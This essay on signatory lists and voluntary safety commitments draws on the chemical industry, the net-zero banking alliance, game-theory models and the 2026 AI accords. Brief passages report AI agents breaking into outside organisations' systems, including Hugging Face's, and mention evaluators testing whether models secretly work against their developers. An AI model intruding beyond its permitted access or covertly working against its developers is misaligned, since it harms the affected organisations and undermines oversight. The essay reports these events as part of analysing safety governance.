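Proponents of self-regulation hoped that members would press one another to meet a common standard, much as DiMaggio and Powell's theory would predict. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could overcome such pressure, and that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties. However, toxic releases were only one of the programme's concerns, which also included worker safety and chemical transport. The members may also have differed from non-members in ways that would have slowed their progress anyway.

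The programme later became stricter. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the association had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with helping the programme improve. He also argues that successful programmes rely on impartial checks and on a threat from government or campaigners.

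In both the chemical and AI industries, one company's accident can damage the reputation of the others. This gives careful companies a reason to bring careless ones into a commitment, even if including them makes the list a less reliable guide to good conduct. But the chemical industry's Responsible Care program covered far more companies than a frontier AI commitment does, and the law required those companies to publish the figures that showed the gap between what they promised and what they did. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. They also compete to release new models within months of one another, while a chemical maker can sell much the same product for years, so a safety delay is likely to harm an AI developer's business more.

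### Departures from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Copying could also shrink a list, if members leave because others have left. The clearest recent case is the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the finance arm of the United Nations Environment Programme launched in April 2021 with 43 banks. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050 and to publish interim targets. By 2024 the alliance had more than 140 members, including the six largest American banks.

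All six left within five weeks, followed by large banks in other countries.

| Date | Banks that left |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs |
| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo |
| 31 December 2024 | Citigroup, Bank of America |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 17 January 2025 | Bank of Montreal, CIBC, National Bank of Canada, TD |
| March 2025 | Sumitomo Mitsui, MUFG |
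| July–August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays, UBS |

In April 2025 the remaining members voted to relax the requirement to align their business with a 1.5°C limit on global warming. Large banks kept leaving. The alliance suspended its work in late August and closed on 3 October 2025 after another vote, although more than 100 banks had stayed until the summer.

#### Political pressure or imitation

The six American banks could each have left because of political and legal pressure, without copying one another. Republican state officials had been investigating the banks' climate commitments since 2022, and Texas was reviewing whether members of the alliance could keep handling its bond sales. A committee of the House of Representatives was examining whether climate alliances broke competition law. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 made federal action against the banks more likely.

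This would explain why they left at about the same time, but each departure may also have made the next more likely. If officials plan to make an example of one American member and there are six, each has a one-in-six chance of being chosen. Once four have left, the chance rises to one in two for those remaining. A bank that was at first willing to stay might then leave, even if the officials had become no more hostile.

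It is harder to tell why the Canadian banks left, because the timing fits several explanations. Four of them left on the same day, the Friday before Trump's inauguration. They had large American businesses, so they may have feared the same officials. They may also have been following their American competitors, or each other.

Barclays provides the most direct evidence that departures influenced one another. When it left in August 2025, it said that most global banks had gone and that the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. This statement is not conclusive, because a bank facing political pressure might prefer to give this reason in public. Still, no AI developer has said as much about the influence of other companies' signatures.

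Political pressure probably started the departures, since it changed sharply just before Goldman Sachs left. Imitation may have mattered more later, when banks outside the United States were deciding whether to stay in an alliance without its largest members. Nobody has separated the two effects, although comparing banks with equally large American businesses but different competitors might do so.

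GLS Bank, a German bank that lends on ethical principles, left early, in 2023, because other members were still financing fossil fuels. It complained that weak members had made the list less meaningful, whereas the American banks left because the commitment had become politically dangerous. The membership count doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

#### What this could mean for AI commitments

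Like a frontier AI commitment, the alliance depended on a few large members. It stopped running after most of the biggest banks left, even though more than 100 banks remained. The general-purpose AI code has lost several small organisations without obvious harm. A withdrawal by OpenAI or Google would probably do far more damage, though it would reduce the signatory count by only one.

A bank that refuses to finance an oil field may lose the business to another bank, just as a developer that withholds a model may lose customers. But the banks' progress was somewhat easier to judge than an AI model's safety, because they published targets and lending data. They also had until 2050 to reach their main goal, while an AI developer may have to decide within weeks whether to release a model.

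American political pressure has not yet had the same effect on AI commitments. The largest American signatories of the EU's general-purpose AI code have stayed despite their government's criticism. Unlike the banks, they would still have to comply with the law behind the code if they left, so they have less to gain by leaving. The Seoul commitments have no such law behind them in most countries, and critics could accuse companies that jointly agree to withhold products of breaking competition law, so those commitments may be more vulnerable to a series of departures than the EU code.

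## Getting the first signatures

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance broke up after its largest members left. Other commitments fail at the start because every company is waiting for someone else to sign. A developer willing to be the eighth signatory won't sign until it sees seven names on the list, but if the other seven are also waiting, the list stays empty.

### Why a list can stay empty

The six developers from the earlier example face this problem once reputation matters. Nobody signs first, because a lone signatory loses 1.5. But once three had signed, the other three would too, and each of the six would get 3.5. Either an empty list or a full one can therefore last. An outsider who saw the empty list could easily conclude that the developers dislike the commitment, even though all six would prefer the full list.

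Some optimism can be enough to produce the first signature. Suppose a developer believes that the list will stay empty unless it signs, and that if it does sign, either all the others will follow or none will. Signing is worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance that they follow is above 30%, the point at which the expected gain (0.3 × 3.5) equals the expected loss (0.7 × 1.5). A developer that sees one name already on the list has less to lose and needs a chance of only 22.5%.

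The third developer needs to look only one step ahead. Signing when there are two names makes it 0.3 worse off than staying out, but its signature brings in the fourth developer, and then the rest. If all six could rely on one another to reason this way, the first would sign. In practice, a developer doesn't know how a rival's board sees the disadvantages of signing, or whether the rival expects anyone else to join.

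### A clause that waits for four signatures

A convener can remove the risk of going first with a minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only once a set number of parties have signed. If the clause requires four signatures, no developer has to do anything until four developers have signed, and staying out before then does no harm to anyone's reputation.

| Other developers that have signed | Signing | Staying out, with the reputational loss | Staying out, without it |
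|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |

With the reputational loss, signing is never worse than staying out, and it is better once three others have signed. A developer no longer has to guess what the others will do, so all six can sign on the first day. A clause requiring three signatures would also work, but one requiring only two would not, because two signatories would still lose 0.5 each.

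The clause is less effective if staying out doesn't harm a developer's reputation. A fifth developer would then get 2.5 by signing and 4 by staying out, so the list stops at four signatories and two outsiders. Every developer would rather be one of the two outsiders, so all six may hold back, hoping that others will fill the four places.

Only a clause requiring all six signatures gets every developer to sign, because a developer that refuses then gets 0 instead of 3.5. But the clause also gives each developer a veto. If one of them had to give up 7 rather than 2.5 to keep the promise, it would refuse, and the other five would get nothing, although they could have gained 2.5 each by going ahead on their own. A developer that had to give up only 2.5 might also refuse if it expected the other five to drop the clause and go ahead, since it would then get 5 as an outsider.

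A single party can gain such a veto, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia. Russia ratified it in November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

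None of the five AI commitments appears to contain a minimum-participation clause. A clause that only counted signatories would suit them poorly, because companies that train no frontier models could bring a frontier commitment into force. A convener could follow the Kyoto Protocol and also require signatures from companies that control, say, 70% of the computing power used to train the largest models, though this might give two or three companies a veto.

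### Other ways to start a list

Signing together at a summit gives much of the same protection without a written clause. Officials negotiate with each company in private, tell it who else has agreed, and announce all the names on one day. The White House list opened with seven companies and the Seoul list with 16, so no company had to appear alone. The method relies on an official who can reach every important company and whom the companies trust. It works best for a small group, and it does little for a company still undecided when the summit ends.

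A convener can instead recruit a few companies first by offering them a benefit for signing. In the six-developer example, the first signatory would need a benefit worth just over 1.5, the second just over 0.9 and the third just over 0.3, and the others would then join without one. The benefit could be lighter paperwork or a better chance of a government contract. It makes sense to start with prominent companies if others pay more attention to them, but the study of the Equator Principles gives some reason for doubt, since the founding banks put no more pressure on their lending partners than later members did.

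Companies can also protect themselves by making conditional commitments, which bind only if named others, or enough others, make them too. Each company can set its own condition, which helps when they disagree about how many signatures are enough. Suppose three developers will accept a limit if at least three companies do, two will accept it if at least five do, and one will accept it only if all six do. If each developer makes its conditional commitment in writing, all six commitments take effect.

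Two withdrawals can undo such a set of promises. If the developer that insisted on all six withdraws, five remain and their conditions still hold. If one of the three least demanding developers then withdraws, only four remain, so the two that wanted five leave. That leaves two developers that each wanted three, so their promises no longer hold either.

In an assurance contract, signatures take effect only once the number of signatories reaches a target. Crowdfunding sites work similarly, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding goal. Some assurance contracts also keep signatories' names secret until enough have signed. A company can sign one of these without appearing on a list with only one other name or annoying its investors over a commitment that never takes effect.

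Keeping signatures secret until an assurance contract meets its target delays any bandwagon effect, because other companies can't learn from the early signatures or feel embarrassed by their own absence. Companies must also trust whoever keeps the names. Secrecy protects them less when there are only six candidates, because if a contract needing five signatures fails, reporters will ask each of the six whether it signed.

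### When a low count does harm

Hiding an early count makes sense if the count would discourage companies that might otherwise have signed. A developer that sees one name on a new list might think there is a 50% chance that the industry is keen and everyone will follow, and a 50% chance that it is reluctant and nobody will. That developer would sign, because it needs only a 22.5% chance that others will follow.

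But suppose the developer waits a month and still sees one name. If the list would stay that short only 20% of the time in a keen industry, and 90% of the time in a reluctant one, the chance that the industry is keen falls to 18%, and the developer stays out. The single name does no harm on the first day, when other companies have not had time to join, but after a month it deters the developer because it is evidence that they have looked at the commitment and declined.

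A low count matters less when few companies are eligible. Six signatures would seem low for a code that airlines and banks can sign, but not for an accord limited to the handful of companies that train frontier models. A low count can even encourage companies to sign when it is close to a target. Under the four-signature clause, a developer that sees three names knows its signature will bring the agreement into force.

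Organizers of AI commitments have mostly avoided the problem by publishing many names at once. The marking code's first published list had about 190 names, and nobody outside the European Commission saw a shorter version.

### Proposals for laboratories and researchers

People who work on AI safety have proposed several of these remedies for frontier developers. One is for precautions that would burden a single laboratory and achieve little unless others took them too. Each laboratory would promise to take the precaution once it was assured that all other frontier laboratories would too, and would specify what assurance it would accept. Otherwise, a laboratory could claim for years that it wasn't yet convinced. Because the promise depends on all the laboratories, any one of them could block the precaution, including one with no interest in it.

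*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a dangerous test result, rather than a number of signatures, should trigger a pause. Developers would test their most advanced models for abilities such as helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would do the same once notified. All would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

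The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire a single auditor whose findings would apply to all of them, or pause because the law required it. Joining a voluntary version requires little of a developer until a model fails its tests, so the first signatures should be easier to get than signatures on a promise to stop work at once. Keeping the commitment becomes difficult when a developer has to halt a profitable project because of a problem in a competitor's model.

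Lack of agreement in principle doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. But the proposal doesn't specify how dangerous a result would have to be to justify a pause, and competitors that agree to withhold products may break antitrust law. A shared auditor that tells developers about dangerous results could ease some of the legal concern, since they wouldn't have to deal with one another directly.

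#### A pledge by researchers

A 2026 proposal is addressed to AI companies' employees rather than to the companies. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would each promise to stop working on more capable models for a number of months, once enough of their peers across the laboratories had made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. A survey would first find out what conditions researchers might accept.

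A website would show the number of signatories at each laboratory, such as 27 at one and 98 at another, without naming the people or the laboratories. This would hide the signatories' identities from their employers, but if one laboratory's total stayed at 27 for months, its other researchers might conclude that almost nobody was willing to sign. According to the proposal, a public tally would be useful even if the walkout never happened, because the public would learn how many researchers were worried enough to risk their jobs.

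The organisers would have to check that each signatory worked at a laboratory, and nobody has found a way to verify a work email address without some risk of exposing its owner. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on American H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China could also face trouble with the authorities. One critic estimated that the less cautious laboratories were two to five months behind the leaders, so they would overtake them during a year-long walkout that didn't include them.

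Many researchers will sign something less demanding than a walkout. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which urged the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. The statement did not ask anyone to stop working, so we can't tell from it how many would join a walkout.

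### When a rival's expected behavior matters most

In the six-developer example, an empty list and a full one could both last because of the numbers chosen. Fudenberg and Koh examined when competition between two AI companies has two such stable outcomes. In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (an all-out race). Safety research advances at a constant speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

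A company's profit grows with its own progress, at a rate *α*, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate *β*. Two equally advanced companies can "pace", meaning they move no faster than safety research. If both race instead, each improves its technology faster by 1 − *g*, but its profit grows faster by only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) because its rival speeds up too. If a company paces while its rival races, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* and still loses profit from the rival's progress.

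These two amounts divide the possible levels of risk into three ranges. If *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the amounts are 0.5 and 1.

| Risk of disaster from racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both companies race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both pace |
| Above 1 | Both pace, and permanent racing is no longer stable |

At low risk, the extra profit from racing is worth the danger even if the rival would have paced. At high risk, a company gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. In the middle range, a company does best to match its rival, whether the rival paces or races. In one of the paper's worked examples, with a risk of 0.9, a company with a small lead over a rival that always races will also race, even though slowing down would get it only about 1.5% less than racing at once.

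The model contains no signatory list, so the idea that signals about other companies should matter most at intermediate risk is an inference, not one of the paper's results. At low risk, a company would race even if it fully believed its rival's promise to hold back. At intermediate risk, a believable promise could change its best choice, and a published signature might be one such signal. However, a signature that requires no sacrifice may not persuade a rival, and real developers have to watch several competitors rather than one. Pacing may also come too late, because in the model a leader that has already moved far ahead of safety research continues to race.

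#### Progress that rivals can't see

Companies can work on a new AI model for months before outsiders know about it. Fudenberg and Koh added such a delay to their theoretical model and found that it makes pacing harder to sustain. With a *g* of 0.5, a company that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. In the middle range of risk, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.

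With this delay, both companies could end up racing at every level of risk, although this result relies on a looser definition of stability. A company's expectations about its rival might therefore matter even when the danger is high. The paper suggests that an outside evaluator working inside a company could shorten the delay by reporting on its unreleased models. A company would have less reason to start racing in secret if it knew its rival would soon find out.

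### Promises backed by penalties

A company in that model can respond to a broken promise only by racing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies promises that carry a separate penalty. Its simulated developers meet in pairs and compete for a large prize. In the main examples, a developer that ignores safety works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one and avoids the cost of precautions, but it may lose everything in a disaster.

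If the chance of disaster is below about 33%, taking the risk is better for both the individual developer and the group. Above about 78%, careful development prevails without intervention. Between these levels, everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but careless developers do better individually, so others copy them.

Before each race, the two developers can agree to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a developer that breaks it suffers a penalty that slows its progress. A developer that refuses to agree can work unsafely without penalty.

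In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers offered the agreement, kept it if the other side accepted, and punished a partner that cheated. If the other side refused, they stopped being careful too. An outsider therefore could not benefit from their caution, which removes the main reason for free riding. A company that follows the Seoul commitments makes no such threat, because it promises to restrain itself even if others stay out.

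The penalty has to hurt the cheater much more than the developer that imposes it. In one set of simulations, punishing a cheater cut its speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. When punishing slowed both by 1, some developers accepted the agreement and then broke it. Even so, careless development was less common in the middle range than in simulations with the same penalties but no agreements. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties, and Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheater's public reputation might serve the same purpose.

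This result depends on conditions that published signatory lists mostly lack. Each simulated developer can see whether its partner cheated, while outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company has kept a vague promise. The agreements are between pairs, so the model has no equivalent of a growing signatory count. The simulation also assumes that developers copy whoever is doing best, so it cannot be evidence that real developers copy one another.

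### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it is for a company to keep a promise that its competitors haven't made. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

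In the six-developer example, the earlier policy resembles a signature from a company that accepts the loss that comes with signing first. The new condition depends on Anthropic's position in the race. It differs from a promise to pause if others do, because a rival can't satisfy it just by making its own promise.

Other developers made a similar promise in Seoul, eight months after Anthropic published its original policy. But two governments asked them to sign, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's example mattered. Since the Seoul signatories set their own risk limits, it is also hard to say whether the 2026 change conflicts with what Anthropic signed there.

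OpenAI made an exception for competition before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it added a clause to its framework that allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, or both may have been responding to the same competitors. There is no record of any other developer weakening its policy because Anthropic did.

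### The promise to embed outside evaluators

In September 2026, again without waiting for its competitors, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging that his company would do the same.

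This is the clearest known case of one AI developer matching another's safety promise. Altman was responding to a single rival, so he didn't need a long list of signatories to persuade him. But both companies also had another reason to act. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also admitted that its own models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI might have promised closer outside scrutiny even if Anthropic had said nothing.

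*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had prompted those talks with an essay published in July.

#### Whether other developers followed

Support for embedded evaluators spread quickly among company leaders. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), welcomed calls for them and linked to posts by Altman, Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. More than 100 people signed the letter, asking all frontier companies to embed evaluators.

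The other companies' actions have been much less visible. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House accord later that month, but a company can keep the accord's promise of an outside auditor without having the auditor work in its offices. There is no known announcement of an embedded programme at Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, although they could have one without publicising it.

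Google has continued to work with OpenAI and Anthropic on the industry body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Google may therefore have followed its rivals in accepting outside tests but chosen a different way to arrange them.

#### What Anthropic delivered

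The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. The open letter had asked companies not to embed evaluators they did other significant business with.

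Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the original promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, to which METR can publicly object, but it cannot veto METR's findings.

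Anthropic has not offered these terms to everyone. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has narrower access and needs permission to publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on.

#### What OpenAI delivered

On 16 November, about two months after Altman's pledge, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would send a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce would spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire would study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

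Several researchers said that this fell short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. thezvi added that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

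OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and Apollo can report when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo. The agreements therefore let outsiders see some of OpenAI's work, but with less access than an employee has.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise almost immediately, but it has not matched the access that Anthropic gave METR. A researcher who counted only public promises would record the two companies as having made the same commitment. Access also affects whether evaluators can detect hidden progress, because an evaluator who sees one training run may miss a project elsewhere in the company.

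ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls for independent assessment but not employee-level access, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have kept it. Signing a weaker collective commitment later in September may have made it easier for the company to do less than Altman had promised.

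## A few laboratories compared with a platform of many users

Altman needed to see only one rival's promise before making his own, whereas someone deciding whether to try a new payment app is more likely to look at how many people already use it. Much of the research on how growing numbers of participants influence others concerns large groups like the app's users, so it applies only partly to a commitment written for a handful of companies.

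A signature from one of six developers raises the share that has signed by about 17 percentage points, while one person joining a platform with 100,000 potential users raises the share that has joined by 0.001 points, too little for anyone to notice.

A developer is also far more likely than a platform user to decide the outcome. Suppose a commitment takes effect once four of six developers have signed, and each has a 50% chance of signing. One developer's signature is decisive if exactly three of the other five sign, which happens about 31% of the time. On a platform that needs 50,001 of 100,000 users, each also with a 50% chance of joining, one user is decisive if exactly 50,000 of the others join, which happens about 0.25% of the time. If everyone's chance of joining drops to 49%, the developer's chance of being decisive stays near 31%, while the user's falls to about one in 200 billion.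 A developer should therefore consider how its rivals will react to its signature, but a user can safely ignore how others will react.

Six developers also know one another by name and can negotiate before a convener publishes anything. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, adds that a small group can more easily notice when a member breaks an agreement. In his theoretical model, a matchmaker pairs laboratories to share data or computing power and spends the fee it charges them on safety research. Once two laboratories have met, they might deal directly to avoid the fee, so the matchmaker threatens to exclude any that do from later deals.

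Suppose a laboratory gains 4 from each yearly deal after paying 1 as its half of the fee. If it values each year's deal at 90% of the previous year's, it would lose 36 by being excluded from later deals, far more than the 1 it would save by cheating. If it values each year's deal at only 10% of the previous year's, it would lose about 0.44, so it cheats. Kapelko expects laboratories to care about future deals because the same few companies will keep meeting. But a laboratory that expects one company to win the race soon may care little about later deals.

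### How large platforms reach critical mass

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied network effects, which make a product such as the telephone more useful to each customer as more people use it. Customers have to guess how large the network will become, and their guesses can come true.

Suppose a payment app costs each user €3 in time and trouble, and is worth €1 to them for every 10,000 other people who use it. If 100,000 people all expect the others to join, each would gain about €7 by joining, so they all join. If they all expect nobody else to join, nobody does. The critical mass is 30,000 users, when the app is worth €3 to the next person.

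The app's owner can pay people to join until the app reaches that point. If people look only at the current number of users, the owner must pay the first person €3, the 15,000th €1.50 and the 30,000th almost nothing. The owner would spend about €45,000 in total, and the remaining 70,000 people would join without payment.

A platform with two kinds of user can also subsidise just one kind, whose presence then attracts the other, a strategy Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien analysed in *Chicken & Egg* (2003). For example, a job site is useful to employers only if job seekers use it, and vice versa. The site can let job seekers in free, or even pay them, and then charge employers to reach them.

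### What carries over to a safety commitment

Someone who doesn't use the payment app gets nothing from the 100,000 people who do. But in the six-developer example, a developer that doesn't sign still gets 5 when the other five do, because their caution makes it safer too. Their signatures therefore make the commitment better without giving the last company any more reason to join.

A commitment can still have a network effect if members receive something that outsiders don't. The European Commission planned two task forces for signatories of the EU code on marking AI-generated content, where they would share practices and comment on how the measures work. Membership may be more valuable once the leading AI companies have joined, though a company would learn less from each additional member as the groups grow.

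The marking code also has two sides, like a job site, because it has separate sections for providers and users of AI systems. A newspaper may find it easier to label its pictures if its software supplier has already marked them, so signatures from suppliers could attract newspapers. The Commission hasn't published the order in which organisations signed, so outsiders cannot check whether this has happened.

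A convener of a frontier commitment could recruit customers before developers. If several governments and large banks promised to buy AI services only from signatories, developers would have a commercial reason to sign even if none of their rivals had. This would be Caillaud and Jullien's method with buyers in place of job seekers, but the buyers would need a reason to accept fewer suppliers.

Subsidising the first members works differently in a small group. The app's owner can start with any 30,000 people, but a frontier commitment with three obscure signatories is unlikely to reassure OpenAI about what Google will do. The convener must persuade particular companies to join, and a company that knows it is essential can demand changes to the text in return for signing.

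Kapelko argues that his matchmaker would not need a critical mass, because even the first deal would pay for some safety research. But he acknowledges that research intended to improve safety can also make models more capable, in which case each deal might speed up the race.

### Experiments that showed people others' choices

Researchers can test the effect of a count far more easily on members of the public than on companies. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did so in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let 14,341 people, most of them from a website popular with teenagers, listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked for free.

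The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a group that saw only the names of the songs and bands. They placed the others in eight separate "worlds", where participants also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero. Since the songs were identical and assignment was random, large differences between the worlds could come only from early visitors' choices and later visitors' reactions to them.

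When people could see download counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less so. It was also harder to predict which songs would succeed, although the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among listeners who saw no counts, but first in one group that saw them and 40th in another. The gap in popularity and the unpredictability were both greater in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the screen.

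In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the counts so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Many songs kept some of their false popularity, but the best ones gradually recovered. People who saw the reversed counts also downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the apparent favourites disappointed them.

Signing a petition is closer to joining a commitment because both involve a signature. For *Social Information and Political Participation on the Internet* (2011), Helen Margetts, Peter John, Tobias Escher and Stéphane Reissfelder asked several hundred people whether they would sign petitions and give small sums to various causes. They gave some participants varying figures for how many others had taken part and gave a control group no figure. The information had a much stronger effect when the figure was above a million than when it was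 smaller.

A later study of real petitions suggests that counts may redirect signatures without adding to them. In *How Digital Design Shapes Political Participation* (2018), Scott Hale and colleagues, including Margetts and John, examined what happened when the British government's petition website began displaying the fastest-growing petitions on its home page. Total signatures per day did not rise significantly, but the most popular petitions gained signatures at the expense of others.

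#### Why companies may react differently

These experiments are good evidence that a count of other people's choices can change what people do, but they are a poor guide to AI developers. It is hard to listen to 48 songs with equal care, so a download count helps people choose where to start. A developer already knows about the commitment its government wants it to sign and can pay lawyers to read all of it.

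A listener who chooses badly also loses only a few minutes, while a developer could lose its main product. Developers may also have more at stake in each other's choices, because a company that stays off a list might gain market share from rivals that sign, and listeners don't compete for market share when they download songs.

A developer probably pays more attention to the share of its competitors that has signed a commitment than to the total number of signatures. There are too few AI developers for any list of them to reach a million, but six signatures would cover every developer in a group of six, while a million signatures on a British petition would still leave most of the country uncommitted.

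Salganik and his colleagues could also compare how the same songs fared in eight separate groups of listeners. There is only one group of frontier developers, so nobody can rerun the White House list of 2023 with a different first signatory to see whether Apple would join sooner.

### The making of the 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of private conversations, and the companies agreed to it before the public saw any list. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Zuckerberg sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), they discussed concerns about AI regulation, and Zuckerberg then approached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about principles that the main companies could accept.

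Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives before the lunch on 29 September, and Huang gathered support. Stan notes that Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said Huang and government officials had helped shape the text. The whole process took five days from the dinner on 24 September.

*Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese article that draws on American reports, names five executives whose support Huang sought: Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. All but Nadella signed, as did Zuckerberg and Huang, for a total of six executives. Trump also signed and published the text that evening.

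The published list cannot have persuaded any of the six, but one executive's private agreement may have persuaded another. Huang could have told Pichai that Meta had agreed, or told Brockman that Google and Anthropic had. Nvidia also supplies chips that the other companies need, so its position resembles that of the banks that pressed their lending partners to adopt the Equator Principles. There is no evidence that Huang used this advantage. If he did, it wasn't enough to persuade Nadella, whose company is among Nvidia's largest customers.

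The text was also easy to accept. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The accord does not address the pace of development, the question that divided the signatories most, so all of them could support audits without settling it. Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Altman had called for slower development that month, while Huang had rejected calls for a pause and Zuckerberg wanted each laboratory to set its own pace.

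### The guests who did not sign

The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) counts 31 guests at the lunch. Fewer than 25 companies attended without signing, because the guests included officials such as Trump's chief of staff, and some companies sent more than one person. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and two executives of Palantir among those who attended without signing.

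AMD and Palantir may have considered the accord irrelevant to them, since it is addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models and neither is known mainly for training them. That explanation is less plausible for Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own large models.

There is no known public explanation from Microsoft or Amazon. Both companies rent out computing power and sell access to other developers' models, so their lawyers may have wanted to know whether they would become responsible for auditing models they didn't build. Five days may not have been long enough to find out. The companies may also have disliked a text that a competitor had drafted. Any of these reasons would be enough, and no public evidence favours one over the others.

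No later signature has been reported. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) still gives the number of signatories as six. The law firm's article is dated 26 October but was probably written early that month, since it describes the events as having happened in the past week. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), dated 30 October, mentions no new signatories.

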